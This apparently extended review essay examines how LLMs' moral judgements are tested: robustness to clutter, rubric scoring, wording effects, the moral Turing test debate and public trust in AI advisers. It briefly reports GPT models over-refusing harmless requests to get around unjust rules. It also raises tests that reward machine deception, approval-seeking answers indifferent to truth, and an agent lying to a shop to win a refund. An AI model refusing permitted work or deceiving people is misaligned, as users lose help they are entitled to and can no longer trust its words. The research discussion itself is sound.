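Some of the questions had an obvious answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. Adding an unpleasant passage lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral option on these questions by an average of about 30 percentage points. But compared with a neutral passage, the largest drop for any model was about 9 points, so much of the effect probably came from adding irrelevant text of any kind. In harder dilemmas, the passages moved the models' probabilities by an average of 10 to 21 points. Telling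 models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help.

But most of these models were very small, and GPT-4.1 was consistently less affected. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight larger or newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used 1,000 cases and three kinds of distraction: the passages from Shaw and colleagues, irrelevant details within the case, and an unrelated earlier chat.

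Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case with and without the distraction. To compare the lists without a human reader or an AI judge, the researchers converted each feature into a string of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. They matched each feature with the closest one in the other list, scored each match for similarity, and averaged the scores. Two features with the same meaning would score close to 1.

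The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but they seem to have had little effect on what the lists covered. As a check, the researchers tested a much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, and several of its scores were no better than those for unrelated cases.

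This is good evidence that recent models can ignore clutter in a written case, though an average can hide one serious omission. Suppose a model lists ten features for Ethan's visit, and each has a match that scores 0.9 in the cluttered version. The average is 0.9. If the model omits the children's thinness from the cluttered version, and the closest match for that feature scores 0.6, the average is still 0.87. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could also do well by giving the same vague list every time. Their method detects instability but can't show that the original list was right.

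These results also do not contradict those of Shaw and colleagues, who measured what models chose to do. A model might list the same features with and without a story about a foul smell, but weigh them differently and reach a different verdict.

### Marking answers against philosophers' lists

Researchers can check a model's list against MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with marking schemes written by philosophers. The schemes list what a good analysis should include and how important each point is, and an AI judge checks which points a model's answer covers. In Zhu and Lazar's rescoring, 13 models averaged 70.9%. It was unclear whether this was low, because nobody had asked people to write the same analyses. A good human answer might have scored 60% or 95%.

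The philosophers had to write marking schemes that listed everything that mattered, while the models had to write analyses, which might sensibly leave out minor points. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write marking schemes too. Claude Opus 4.6's schemes covered 89.0% of the philosophers' points by weight, GPT-5.4's covered 88.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6%. The models' analyses of the same cases had covered only about 70%.

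The models evidently have more knowledge of these cases than their answers show. But even the marking schemes from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2% of the points, compared with 54.4% for its analyses, so either small models understand a great deal about morality or listing plausible considerations is fairly easy.

 

Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. A criterion might require an answer to raise a point and explain how it affects the conclusion, so an answer that did only one got no credit. They had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria against the benchmark's rules, and 44% were reworded. The models' average score then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

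Some of the original criteria probably were unfair, but looser criteria will raise almost anyone's score. Explaining how a consideration affects the conclusion is also part of moral reasoning, so removing that requirement could make the test easier by leaving out something it should measure. With the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9%, so the test does little to show which gives better moral advice.

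### When rewording reverses a verdict

Researchers can find some errors without knowing the right answer by asking the same question in two ways. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to LLMs and a representative sample of 285 Americans. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

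When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually preferred doing nothing to taking action, and this **omission bias** was stronger than in people. A second study, with 490 people, found the same bias. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when the question was reworded to swap the actions that "yes" and "no" stood for. The human participants had no such tendency.

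Invented answers show how this can reverse a verdict. In one of the cluttered cases from *Discerning What Matters*, Nguyen has to decide whether to switch off his dying grandmother's life support, as she has asked. Suppose researchers ask a model two versions of the question many times.

| Question | Model answers "no" | What "no" means | Model favours leaving it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should Nguyen have the life support switched off? | 80% | Leave it on | 80% |
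| Should Nguyen keep her on life support? | 60% | Switch it off | 40% |

The model usually answers "no" to both questions, so its usual verdict changes from leaving the machine on to switching it off. Averaged over the two wordings, 60% of its answers favour leaving the machine on, a mild preference for inaction. Asking only the first question would have given a figure of 80%.

Omission bias isn't necessarily a mistake. Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, which is one reason they refuse to push the man off the footbridge. A model's answers may favour inaction more strongly than most Americans do because they reflect a stricter version of this principle. But no plausible moral theory makes the grandmother's treatment depend on how the question is phrased, so a model that reverses its verdict when the phrasing changes must be wrong at least once.

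Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that LLMs' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about LLMs' moral judgements, including how closely those judgements matched people's, did not hold up.

LLMs' moral judgements can also vary with who is involved in a case. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which nine LLMs faced dilemmas involving people who differed in characteristics covered by discrimination law, such as race or age. All nine showed significant biases, though which groups they favoured depended on the model and the dilemma.

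No one appears to have published a repeat of the yes/no test with models from 2026, whose answers may be steadier. Anyone using a chatbot for moral advice can run a rough version of the test by asking their question again in a new chat, worded the other way round.

### Whether verdicts on different cases fit together

A model can give the same answer to every wording of a question and still contradict itself between cases. Lazar describes a test for such contradictions that doesn't need an agreed right answer. The researchers took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, from weakest to strongest. One set might describe saving 10 lives, then 20, and so on. The models then chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated alternatives, 20 times per pair.

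If a model prefers saving 10 lives to some alternative in half of its choices, it should prefer saving 20 lives to that alternative at least as often. The models could rank the seven versions correctly about 97% of the time, but the best models scored only 70% to 80% for keeping to that order when they compared the versions with something else. GLM 4.5 Base, a model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, scored 10%. That training evidently helps a great deal, but the remaining inconsistencies make it harder to predict a model's verdict on a new case from its verdicts on old ones.

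Models can also apply a sensible principle too widely. Lazar's group asked models to help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, when helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not refusal was justified. Grok tended to help in both kinds of case, while Claude and Gemini were better at telling them apart. Lazar thinks the problem comes from how companies train models to follow rules, not from an inability to judge these cases.

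Lazar thinks that moral reasoning about a single written case is now "either solved or solvable", and that coherence between cases is the harder problem. Lazar's group produced much of the evidence for this, though also the discouraging results with cluttered cases. Others remain sceptical. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats models' failures as evidence against robust moral competence, even if their answers sometimes seem appropriate or persuasive. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. They call for tests designed to expose imitation as well as tests of competence.

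### What "correct" can mean when people disagree

The simplest standard is agreement with the majority. Of the 69 papers in the survey, 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, often from crowd workers. But a majority can be wrong. *Discerning What Matters* gives the example of a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. It would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so its perfect score wouldn't show that it could do mathematics.

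Majority opinion can also contradict itself, even when every individual is consistent. Suppose three people agree that Nguyen should have the machine switched off only if the grandmother is thinking clearly and a clear request from her settles the matter.

| | Is she thinking clearly? | Does a clear request settle it? | Switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person B | Yes | No | No |
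| Person C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, yet a majority accepts each condition and a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model that matched the majority on all three questions would score 100% for agreement while contradicting itself.

Experts are a better standard where they know something the public doesn't, but moral philosophers disagree about verdicts too. MoReBench partly avoids this problem by marking whether an answer covers the right considerations. Two philosophers can agree that the grandmother's wishes and her state of mind both matter and still disagree about the machine. The choice of experts still affects the result. *Discerning What Matters* recruited its philosophers through the researchers' professional networks, and they specialised in analytic moral philosophy, so they may have shared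 assumptions that other traditions reject.

Testing a model for internal consistency can reveal errors without anyone having to choose between moral views. But it can't show that the model's views are good, because a model that always put property before human life could be perfectly consistent. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes a related approach. It measures competence by structural conditions instead of comparing models with people, and does so before anyone decides which values a model should have.

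Snoswell and colleagues propose a standard that combines these ideas, based on what people in a diverse society expect of one another. A reasonable agent's verdicts stay within an acceptable range, and it can give adequate reasons for them. It treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. Under this standard, a model could advise Nguyen either way about the life support, as long as it didn't change its advice when he rephrased the question. Somebody still has to decide where the acceptable range ends, and only 10 of the 69 papers tested whether models' verdicts fell within such a range.

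## Would passing the test show that an AI can make moral judgements?

Passing a short written test would show that readers accept the AI's answers, not that the AI can make moral judgements. Philosophers disagree about whether a harder test could show more. Aharoni and colleagues wrote only that a machine that passed the original test would qualify for "some definitions of moral intelligence".

### Why behaviour might be enough

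In *The Moral Turing Test: a defense* (2024), the philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn defends the MTT as a sufficient test of whether an AI can act morally. If he is right, any AI that passes acts morally, but an AI that fails may also act morally. Antipov's *The Moral Turing Test within the Frameworks for Normalizing Attitudes towards AI* (2025) takes Bohn's "acting morally" to mean having enough autonomy to choose an action that counts as moral. The test doesn't require a theory of what makes the action moral, just as Turing's game didn't require a definition of thinking.

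Some familiar objections cite people or machines that act morally but fail the test. A small child would fail a conversation about ethics, and a machine might fail because returning every lost wallet reveals that it is a machine. Bohn can accept that both act morally, because he claims only that passing is sufficient. To refute him, a critic needs an example of a machine that passes without acting morally.

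The main argument for relying on behaviour is that people already judge each other by it. Johansson (2010), in *The Functional Morality of Robots*, argues for judging robots by the same criteria, which are what they do and whether their reasons show that they understood the situation. She concludes that people should hold a robot morally responsible if it passes an MTT. Novelli, in *Psychopathic Killer Robots!*, makes the related point that nobody can directly observe anyone else's mental states. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm also accept that the moral actions of people and robots can be judged only by performance.

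This is a good argument against holding machines to a standard that no human could meet. But people have evidence about a colleague besides her behaviour. They know that she has a body like theirs and has probably been hurt and frightened, so they can reasonably assume that she means roughly what they mean by "cruel". An LLM has no such history, and it learned to write from text in which people express their moral understanding. It might therefore produce many of the usual signs of understanding whether or not it understands anything.

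A pass is evidence of understanding only if a model that understands is more likely to pass than one that doesn't. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model understands what is wrong with robbery. If models with this understanding pass a test 90% of the time and models without it pass 80% of the time, a pass should raise that estimate only to about 22%. If models with it also pass a harder test 90% of the time, but models without it pass only 10% of the time, passing the harder test should raise the estimate to about 69%.

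Diane Proudfoot replied to Bohn in 2024. In Antipov's summary, she objects that a machine could pass because its programmer was cunning or the judge was gullible. For example, a programmer who knows the ten test cases in advance could store a philosopher's answers to them. The machine would pass by printing those answers, although the philosopher made the moral judgements. This would fail if judges could ask whatever they liked for several hours, so Bohn's claim is much more plausible for a long, open test than for a fixed set of questions.

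*In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (Bohn, 2025) replies to Proudfoot. Antipov reports that Bohn takes the test to concern artificial morality, as distinct from human morality. Antipov describes artificial morality as human morality reduced to machine-readable code. This doesn't fit LLMs well, since they learn mostly from text and examples. The distinction makes Bohn's claim easier to defend, but passing the test would no longer show that a machine does what people do when they act morally.

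Bohn's argument also doesn't apply to GPT-4's results against the students. Readers could tell which answers were GPT-4's, so the model failed the test that Bohn defends.

### Imitation or verification

Arnold and Scheutz object that a moral Turing test (MTT) is based on imitation, which can reward deception. Antipov gives the example of a judge who asks, "Are you a machine?" The answer is either honest or a lie, even though the question isn't about morality. In the original MTT, a machine that answers honestly reveals itself and fails, but one that lies might pass.

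A moral Turing test (MTT) that a machine can pass only by hiding what it is penalises honesty. This is a serious flaw in a test of morality, but it affects the original MTT much more than the comparative version, which doesn't require a machine to hide what it is. Nobody told GPT-4 to pose as a student, for example. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) defends Turing against the charge that his test encourages fooling people, and traces that charge largely to a later reinterpretation by Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA. Even if this clears Turing, it doesn't remove the flaw from the original MTT.

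Arnold and Scheutz's other criticism is that a test of this kind doesn't show how the system reached its decision. Suppose two systems both advise a nurse to tell a patient about a medication error. One applies a rule about honesty towards patients, while the other has learned that people rate advice to admit mistakes highly. A judge who reads only this answer can't tell which system wrote it, but the two systems would give different advice in a case where people preferred a lie.

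They propose verification as a better standard. Designers would make the system's behaviour transparent and have it explicitly represent the norms behind its decisions. For example, before a hospital let a delivery robot onto a ward, an inspector could check which norms the robot would apply if a patient fell in front of it. After an accident, investigators could find out which norm it had followed. A test can cover only a sample of cases, but an inspector who understands the decision procedure can also predict what the system will do in untested ones.

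This standard is hard to apply to an LLM, which has no list of norms for an inspector to read. An LLM can write out its reasons for a verdict, but those may not be what produced it. Engineers could add a separate program that blocks any action that breaks an explicit rule. They could then verify its rules, but the LLM's own judgement would remain just as opaque.

Verification also requires somebody to choose the norms, which brings back the disagreement between ethical theories that the MTT was meant to avoid. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm add that no formal system can include every relevant fact and moral rule. Any such system will eventually recommend something unacceptable, and its designers will have to revise it.

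Their example comes from the film *I, Robot*. After a car accident, Detective Spooner is in a river, trying to save a 12-year-old girl from drowning. A robot calculates that he is more likely to survive than she is, so it rescues him and leaves her. A utilitarian could approve of this choice, and so could someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits causing harm as a side effect but not as a means to a good end. But Spooner is certain that a human would have saved the girl.

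Gerdes and Øhrstrøm largely agree with Spooner. They draw on the Danish philosopher Knud Løgstrup, who based ethics on the trust and dependence between particular people, and they conclude that human ethics goes beyond any formal system. The film doesn't really support such a broad conclusion. Many human rescuers would also go to the person they were most likely to save, and a programmer could easily add a rule that prioritises children. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm acknowledge that people have to revise their moral principles too.

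The robot example does show that verification can't replace people's judgements about cases. An inspector could confirm every step of the robot's calculation without settling whether it should have saved the girl. Verification can establish which rule a system follows, but people still have to look at what the rule does in particular cases to decide whether it is good.

### Understanding and concern for the truth

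The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter cares only about the effect on the audience. Critics say something similar about LLMs. Developers first train them to predict text and then often to write answers that people like, and neither kind of training directly rewards truth. On this view, GPT-4 wrote that robbery violates personal autonomy because people tend to like sentences like that, and it did so without any concern for the man at gunpoint.

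Part of this charge is about behaviour and counts only against short tests, because a longer test could check it. An adviser with no concern for what is right would probably change its verdict to suit whoever was asking, or stick to a convenient verdict after learning something that undermined it. A judge can't see this in one paragraph about a robbery, but could describe a family quarrel from the daughter's side and then, in a new conversation, from the mother's. The judge could also push back without giving a reason and see whether the AI gave in. An AI that held its position under pressure, but changed it when given a good reason, would behave quite unlike a bullshitter.

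The rest of the objection is that the machine understands nothing, however well it behaves. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm discuss the best-known argument for this, John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to one another. People outside pass in questions and get back replies that seem to come from a fluent speaker, but the person inside understands neither the questions nor the replies. Searle argued that a computer running a program likewise handles symbols without understanding them.

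If Searle is right, his objection applies to every behavioural test, however long it lasts and whether it covers words or actions. A common reply is that the person in the room is only one part of a system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Philosophers still disagree about this, and no moral Turing test could settle it, because both sides expect the machine to behave in the same way.

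Evidence from inside the model might also help. *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) compares studying a system's behaviour to the work of a field biologist, and examining its internal architecture to that of a physiologist. In the robbery case, researchers could look for an internal representation of the victim's fear, alter it, and see whether the model's verdict changed. If it did, that would be evidence that the fear mattered to the verdict as well as to the wording of the justification. Someone who accepts Searle's argument could still deny that the model understood fear.

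How much an AI's inner understanding matters depends on the purpose of the test. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm point out that Aristotle distinguished being good from merely acting well, and for some purposes acting well is enough. A hospital that wants safe decisions can largely ignore whether the system understands them, as long as it keeps behaving well in new situations. But that understanding matters when someone has to decide whether to blame the machine for a bad decision.

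### Approval and persuasion

Readers may approve of an answer because it is persuasive, even if the judgement behind it is poor. Gary Marcus raised a related doubt about using crowd workers to assess Appiah.

This problem affects any test that uses lay approval as the score, not just tests with short texts. A long conversation could make it worse by giving a persuasive AI more time to win the judge over. The problem doesn't affect behavioural tests that are scored in other ways, such as by checking whether a verdict stays the same when the case is reworded.

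Experimenters could measure how much an AI's skill with words sways judges by having it argue for opposite verdicts. For the driver who must decide whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, one group of judges would read the AI's best argument for helping, and another its best argument for driving on. If 80% of the first group approved and only 10% of the second did, the judges would be responding to more than the AI's skill with words. If 80% approved in both groups, their approval would be almost no evidence that the AI had judged well. Each case would need one clearly indefensible verdict, because both answers to a real dilemma might deserve approval.

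Approval still has some value as evidence. There is no agreed answer key for morality, and people normally check their moral views by finding out whether others accept them on reflection. A test could get closer to this by giving judges the best counterargument and time to think before they rate an answer.

### Words and conduct

*Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* (Thomas and Hussain, 2023) argues that the different versions of the MTT test how well an agent talks about morality and neglect how it acts. This criticism is fair for most LLM experiments, but not for the original comparative test, which used descriptions of real actions.

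Gerdes and Øhrstrøm explain part of the gap with the computer scientist Drew McDermott's distinction between ethical reasoning and ethical decision-making. Ethical reasoning may be complicated, but it has the same structure as other reasoning. Ethical decision-making also involves a conflict between ethics and self-interest. A person can write well about why theft is wrong and still keep a wallet they find. GPT-4 had nothing to gain by excusing the robbery, so its answer is weak evidence of how a model would act if doing the right thing conflicted with its goal. For instance, an AI agent told to get a customer a refund might finish faster by lying to the shop.

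Written answers still reveal something about conduct, because giving advice is itself something a chatbot does, and it can flatter or mislead the person asking. A test of written advice samples that conduct directly, though it reveals much less about what the same model would do with access to a bank account.

This objection therefore applies to written tests, not to behavioural tests in general. Experimenters could address it by giving an AI agent tasks in which the wrong action is the easier way to succeed, then comparing records of its actions with those of people doing the same tasks. Judges would still need to know what each agent knew at the time and which alternatives it had, or they might mistake luck for good judgement.

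### What a pass could support

The easiest conclusion to support is that readers find an AI's moral writing acceptable. A comparative pass with a margin fixed in advance comes close to establishing this for the readers and cases in the experiment. To extend the conclusion to a chatbot's users, researchers would need to recruit a representative sample of them and test the questions they really ask, in full conversations. It would also help to ask people again a few weeks later, when they had seen how the advice turned out.

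A second possible conclusion is that the AI is reliable in a particular domain, such as advising nurses about confidentiality. Readers' approval is weak evidence for this, because one disastrous answer can matter more than a hundred good ones. Researchers would need to test the AI on many representative cases from that domain, using a definition of serious error agreed beforehand with people who know the work.

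A test with few cases cannot show that serious errors are rare. If an AI makes no serious errors in ten independent cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 26%, because an AI with that rate would make none in ten cases about 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error. Even then, the result would apply only to that version of the AI and that kind of case. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm warn that a system that passes an MTT may not make satisfactory decisions in practice, and describe a pass as only an early step towards an artificial moral agent.

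The most ambitious conclusion is that the AI is a moral agent, but reliability isn't enough to show this. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm use the philosopher James Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents. An explicit ethical agent can reason about ethics within a limited domain. A full ethical agent also has free will, consciousness and intentionality, and can be responsible for what it does. A very reliable AI adviser might be an explicit ethical agent without being a full one.

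Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a moral agent doesn't have to be conscious. It needs to be able to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, and she holds that none of these capacities requires consciousness. Bohn may need a view like this to hold that machines can act morally, because he is sceptical about machine consciousness. In the University of Agder's *It's easier said than done to teach ethics and morality*, he compares artificial consciousness to an actor who plays Hamlet without becoming him.

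Researchers could look for evidence of the capacities Semler describes. To test whether an AI responds to moral reasons, they could change one morally relevant fact, such as whether a patient gave consent, and see whether the AI's verdict changed for that reason. To test understanding, they could ask the AI to apply an unfamiliar moral idea to new cases and explain where it stops applying. Behaviour alone might not settle either question, for the reasons Searle gave, but these tests would be much more informative than ratings of ten paragraphs.

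Responsibility is harder to test. Brey (2014) describes the standard philosophical view of a moral agent as a being that can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, that others expect to meet moral standards, and that is responsible and accountable for what it does. A human adviser who gives terrible advice can feel guilty, apologise and make amends. A company can retrain or withdraw a chatbot, but it is unclear whether that holds the chatbot to account or just repairs a product. *When is any agent a moral agent* ties moral agency to whether holding the agent responsible is appropriate, and rejects the MTT as a litmus test for moral agency.

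Someone could avoid this difficulty by defining responsibility more loosely. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* criticises the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders for equating moral responsibility with the ability to cause moral effects, without giving a good reason to replace the term's ordinary meaning. Beavers (2011) fears that judging morality by outputs alone would remove conscience and accountability from ethics, leaving a kind of nihilism. This need not happen, since people can judge a machine by its outputs for some purposes and still expect more of each other. But the risk is a good reason not to accept Johansson's step from passing the test to bearing responsibility.

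A more modest version of the test has the same problem. *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* limits the question to whether a machine can match the morality of a ten-year-old child. Most ten-year-olds could explain why it is wrong to rob someone at gunpoint, but adults don't hold them fully responsible for what they do.

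## Do people credit AI with moral judgement once they know it is an AI?

People give moral advice slightly less credit when they know an AI wrote it, and they are much more reluctant to choose an AI as their adviser without seeing its advice. Meincke and colleagues found that readers chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's in 53.7% of cases when they didn't know who had written it, and in 46.8% when they did. People who saw no advice and only had to choose an adviser chose the AI 27.4% of the time.

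Psychologists call a preference for human over machine advice **algorithm aversion** when the quality of the advice doesn't explain it. Avoiding chatbots after getting bad advice from one doesn't count. To test for algorithm aversion, an experimenter has to keep the advice the same and change only what people believe about its source.

### Why people object to machines deciding

In 2018, before chatbots could write a sensible paragraph about ethics, Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* reported nine studies of decisions about driving, parole, medicine and military action. Participants counted as averse if they found a moral decision less acceptable when a machine made it than when an adult human did.

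In the first study, about 240 Americans and Canadians read that driving can involve life-and-death decisions. Half then read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car, and the other half that a computer program would. On a scale from 1 to 5, acceptability averaged 4.33 for the human driver and 2.80 for the program. The gap was 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

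Bigman and Gray attribute people's aversion to machines making moral decisions to a belief that such decisions require a complete mind, one that can both think and feel. People credit machines with some ability to reason and plan, though less than an adult has, and with almost no ability to feel pain or fear. In the studies, these beliefs statistically accounted for part of the aversion. Worry about bad results can't be the whole explanation, because participants still preferred a human to decide even when they knew the machine's decision had turned out well.

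The evidence is weaker that people object to machines making moral decisions because machines seem unable to feel. When Bigman and Gray made a machine seem more capable of feeling, people found its decisions no more acceptable. Emphasising the machine's superior expertise did make its decisions more acceptable, but only when the advantage was very obvious. The aversion also decreased when the machine only gave advice and a human made the final decision.

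Chatbots mostly give advice, so people's reaction to a self-driving car may be a poor guide to how they see chatbots. The car's program also gave no reasons, whereas an LLM can explain its recommendation in ordinary language. Meincke and colleagues expected this to reduce the aversion, because people can inspect the reasoning before deciding whether to accept it, and fluent language may make the adviser seem more human. Gray later worked with Dillion on the blind comparison of GPT-4o with Appiah.

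### The same advice with and without a label

Meincke and colleagues ran a blind pilot using 20 dilemmas from Appiah's column, and all three groups of judges chose GPT-4's advice more often than Appiah's.

| Judges | Chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's |
|---|---|
| People recruited online | 59.6% |
| Clergy and academics | 55.5% |
| MBA students | 51.3% |
| All judges | 57% |

Only the online group's preference was statistically significant on its own. When judges rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice, the experts gave an average of just under 5 out of 7 and rated 37% of the advice a 6 or 7. No group rated the two sources significantly differently, so the pilot found no evidence that Appiah's advice was more useful.

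In the main study, each of the 642 participants saw five of the same dilemmas.

| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, labelled | Which advice was more useful | 46.8% |
| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, unlabelled | Which advice was more useful | 53.7% |

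The AI's share rose from 27.4% to 46.8% after people read its advice, but the question also changed, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the rise. Someone could find GPT-4's advice more useful and still prefer to hear from a person, perhaps because a person would understand what it is like to discover an affair. An experimenter could test how much of the rise the new question explains by showing people both pieces of labelled advice and then asking which source they would consult about their next problem.

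Comparing the last two groups gives the cleanest test of the label's effect. With labels, about seven more choices in every hundred went to Appiah instead of GPT-4. The odds of choosing GPT-4 were 1.38 times as high without labels (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.73). This is good evidence of a small effect. Even with labels, Appiah's lead in these choices wasn't statistically significant.

Under the stricter definition, the evidence of algorithm aversion is the seven-point difference between labelled and unlabelled advice. Meincke and colleagues describe the share choosing the human as algorithm aversion in all three groups. That can't be right for the unlabelled group, where 46.3% chose the human without knowing which advice was the AI's.

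Some of that difference may come from respect for an expert and not from dislike of an AI. Participants also rated each piece of advice for usefulness, and the estimates from the researchers' statistical model give these averages on the seven-point scale:

| | Source shown | Source hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's advice | 4.90 | 5.05 |
| Appiah's advice | 5.18 | 4.94 |

Showing the source lowered GPT-4's rating by about 0.15 points, which wasn't significant on its own, and raised Appiah's by about 0.24. The label therefore seems to have helped Appiah, a columnist, at least as much as it hurt GPT-4. Comparing an AI with an ordinary member of the public might show a smaller effect, because learning that a stranger wrote something gives readers little reason to rate it higher.

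The results also varied between dilemmas. In four of the 20, people who had read the AI's advice were less likely to choose the AI than people who had read no advice. These dilemmas, such as whether to move someone's unattended belongings on a beach, were less emotional than the others. In these cases, Appiah had given clear instructions, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, but it makes sense that people who wanted to know what to do would be disappointed by a general discussion of fairness.

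Because of a programming error, participants never saw most of the planned attention checks. Any inattentive participants probably made the effect of the labels look smaller than it was. But everyone was choosing advice for a stranger who had written to a newspaper, so the results may not apply to people with a serious problem of their own. Garcia and colleagues found that raters agreed less with answers they suspected an AI had written, which is weaker evidence for the same effect.

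### The expectation that a machine will calculate

Knowing that an adviser is an AI can also change what people expect it to recommend. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four UK studies with 2,604 people in total. They wrote the advice themselves, so the results are about the idea of an AI adviser rather than any particular LLM.

In the first two studies, with 1,008 and 1,030 people, each participant read advice from either two human experts or two AI advisers, one utilitarian and one not. In one dilemma, people are hiding in a cellar from enemy soldiers, and a baby's crying will give them away unless someone smothers it. The utilitarian adviser recommended killing the baby because the overall consequences would be better, while the non-utilitarian one said that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. Each kind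 of adviser gave identical reasons whether it was human or AI.

Participants trusted the AI advisers less, were less willing to rely on them again and were more inclined to blame anyone who followed their advice. The effects were modest. The standardised coefficients for trust were 0.12 in the first study and 0.29 in the second, and Myers and Everett had treated 0.3 as small to medium when planning the studies. Average trust in the AI advisers was still above the midpoint of the scale.

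People's distrust of utilitarian advisers may partly reflect disagreement, because people trust advisers who share their views. In the first study, participants trusted utilitarian advisers less when the killing was the means of saving others, as with the baby, and more when the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from several patients into a room with one person. These results largely match the participants' own views, since 70.3% favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect cases but only 42.3% did in the others. After the researchers controlled for whether participants agreed with the adviser, participants still trusted utilitarian advisers slightly less in both kinds of case (coefficient 0.09).

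The second study included dilemmas in which nobody had to die. In one, an engineer called Janet must choose between spending a week rebuilding houses for people in need and spending it with her mother, who is lonely and housebound after an operation. Participants had less trust in an adviser who told Janet to rebuild the houses than in one who told her to stay with her mother. This difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' agreement with the advice. Only advisers who recommended killing were still trusted less (coefficient 0.11).

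That disadvantage was larger for human advisers than for AI ones. Perhaps people see a cold recommendation as a sign of bad character in a person but expect it from a machine. Myers and Everett suggest that an AI could therefore be useful for raising options that a human adviser would be embarrassed to mention.

Participants did expect AI advisers to be utilitarian. In the second study, non-utilitarian advice surprised them more when it came from an AI than when it came from a human. The last study, with 377 people, tested this expectation without labelling the advisers as AI or human. In one dilemma, an armed man tells James that he will blow up the building unless James kills a colleague at random. Participants saw four advisers' answers to this dilemma and two variations on it.

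| Adviser | Kill one to save 5? | Same case, with Julie instead of James | Kill one to save about 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never utilitarian | No | No | No |
| Responds to the numbers | No | No | Yes |
| Responds to the wrong detail | No | Yes | No |

The researchers then told participants that at least one adviser was an AI. When asked which was most likely to be the AI, 48.5% chose the one that was always utilitarian, about twice the share expected from random guessing. The most common choice for the human was the adviser that always refused to kill, at 38.2%.

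In an earlier version with 189 people, no adviser was always utilitarian, and participants thought the adviser that responded to the wrong detail was most likely to be the AI. They may therefore think a machine can go wrong either by following a calculation too rigidly or by making senseless errors, and which of these they expect could depend on the advisers they are choosing between.

In both versions, participants placed more trust in the adviser that always refused to kill than in the one that changed its answer when many more lives were at stake. They agreed with the two advisers about equally, so agreement doesn't explain the difference in trust. A good adviser should change its verdict when a morally important fact changes, but people may see this as inconsistency. The behaviour that earns an AI a good score on tests of moral competence could therefore also make people trust it less.

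LLMs often don't fit the stereotype that AI is utilitarian. The GPT-3.5 models' verdicts were no more utilitarian than people's, and GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 tended to prefer inaction. Someone might therefore avoid a chatbot because they expect utilitarian advice that it rarely gives. Good advice may not fully correct this expectation, because even participants who agreed with an AI adviser expected to agree with it less often in future than with a human who had given the same advice.

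### Whether people see a moral agent

**Perceived moral agency** is the belief that something can act on moral reasons and be held responsible for what it does. People can trust an adviser without believing this about it, just as they trust a thermometer, and they can believe it about someone they distrust, such as a con artist.

Liew and colleagues surveyed 758 people in Malaysia, two-thirds of them aged 18 to 20. Participants imagined asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude about problems like consent in a relationship or a conflict between religious belief and personal choice. They then rated the chatbot's agency (its ability to act independently and intentionally) and its morality (its ability to tell right from wrong). Neither rating covered whether the chatbot is to blame for bad advice, so the survey measured only part of moral agency.

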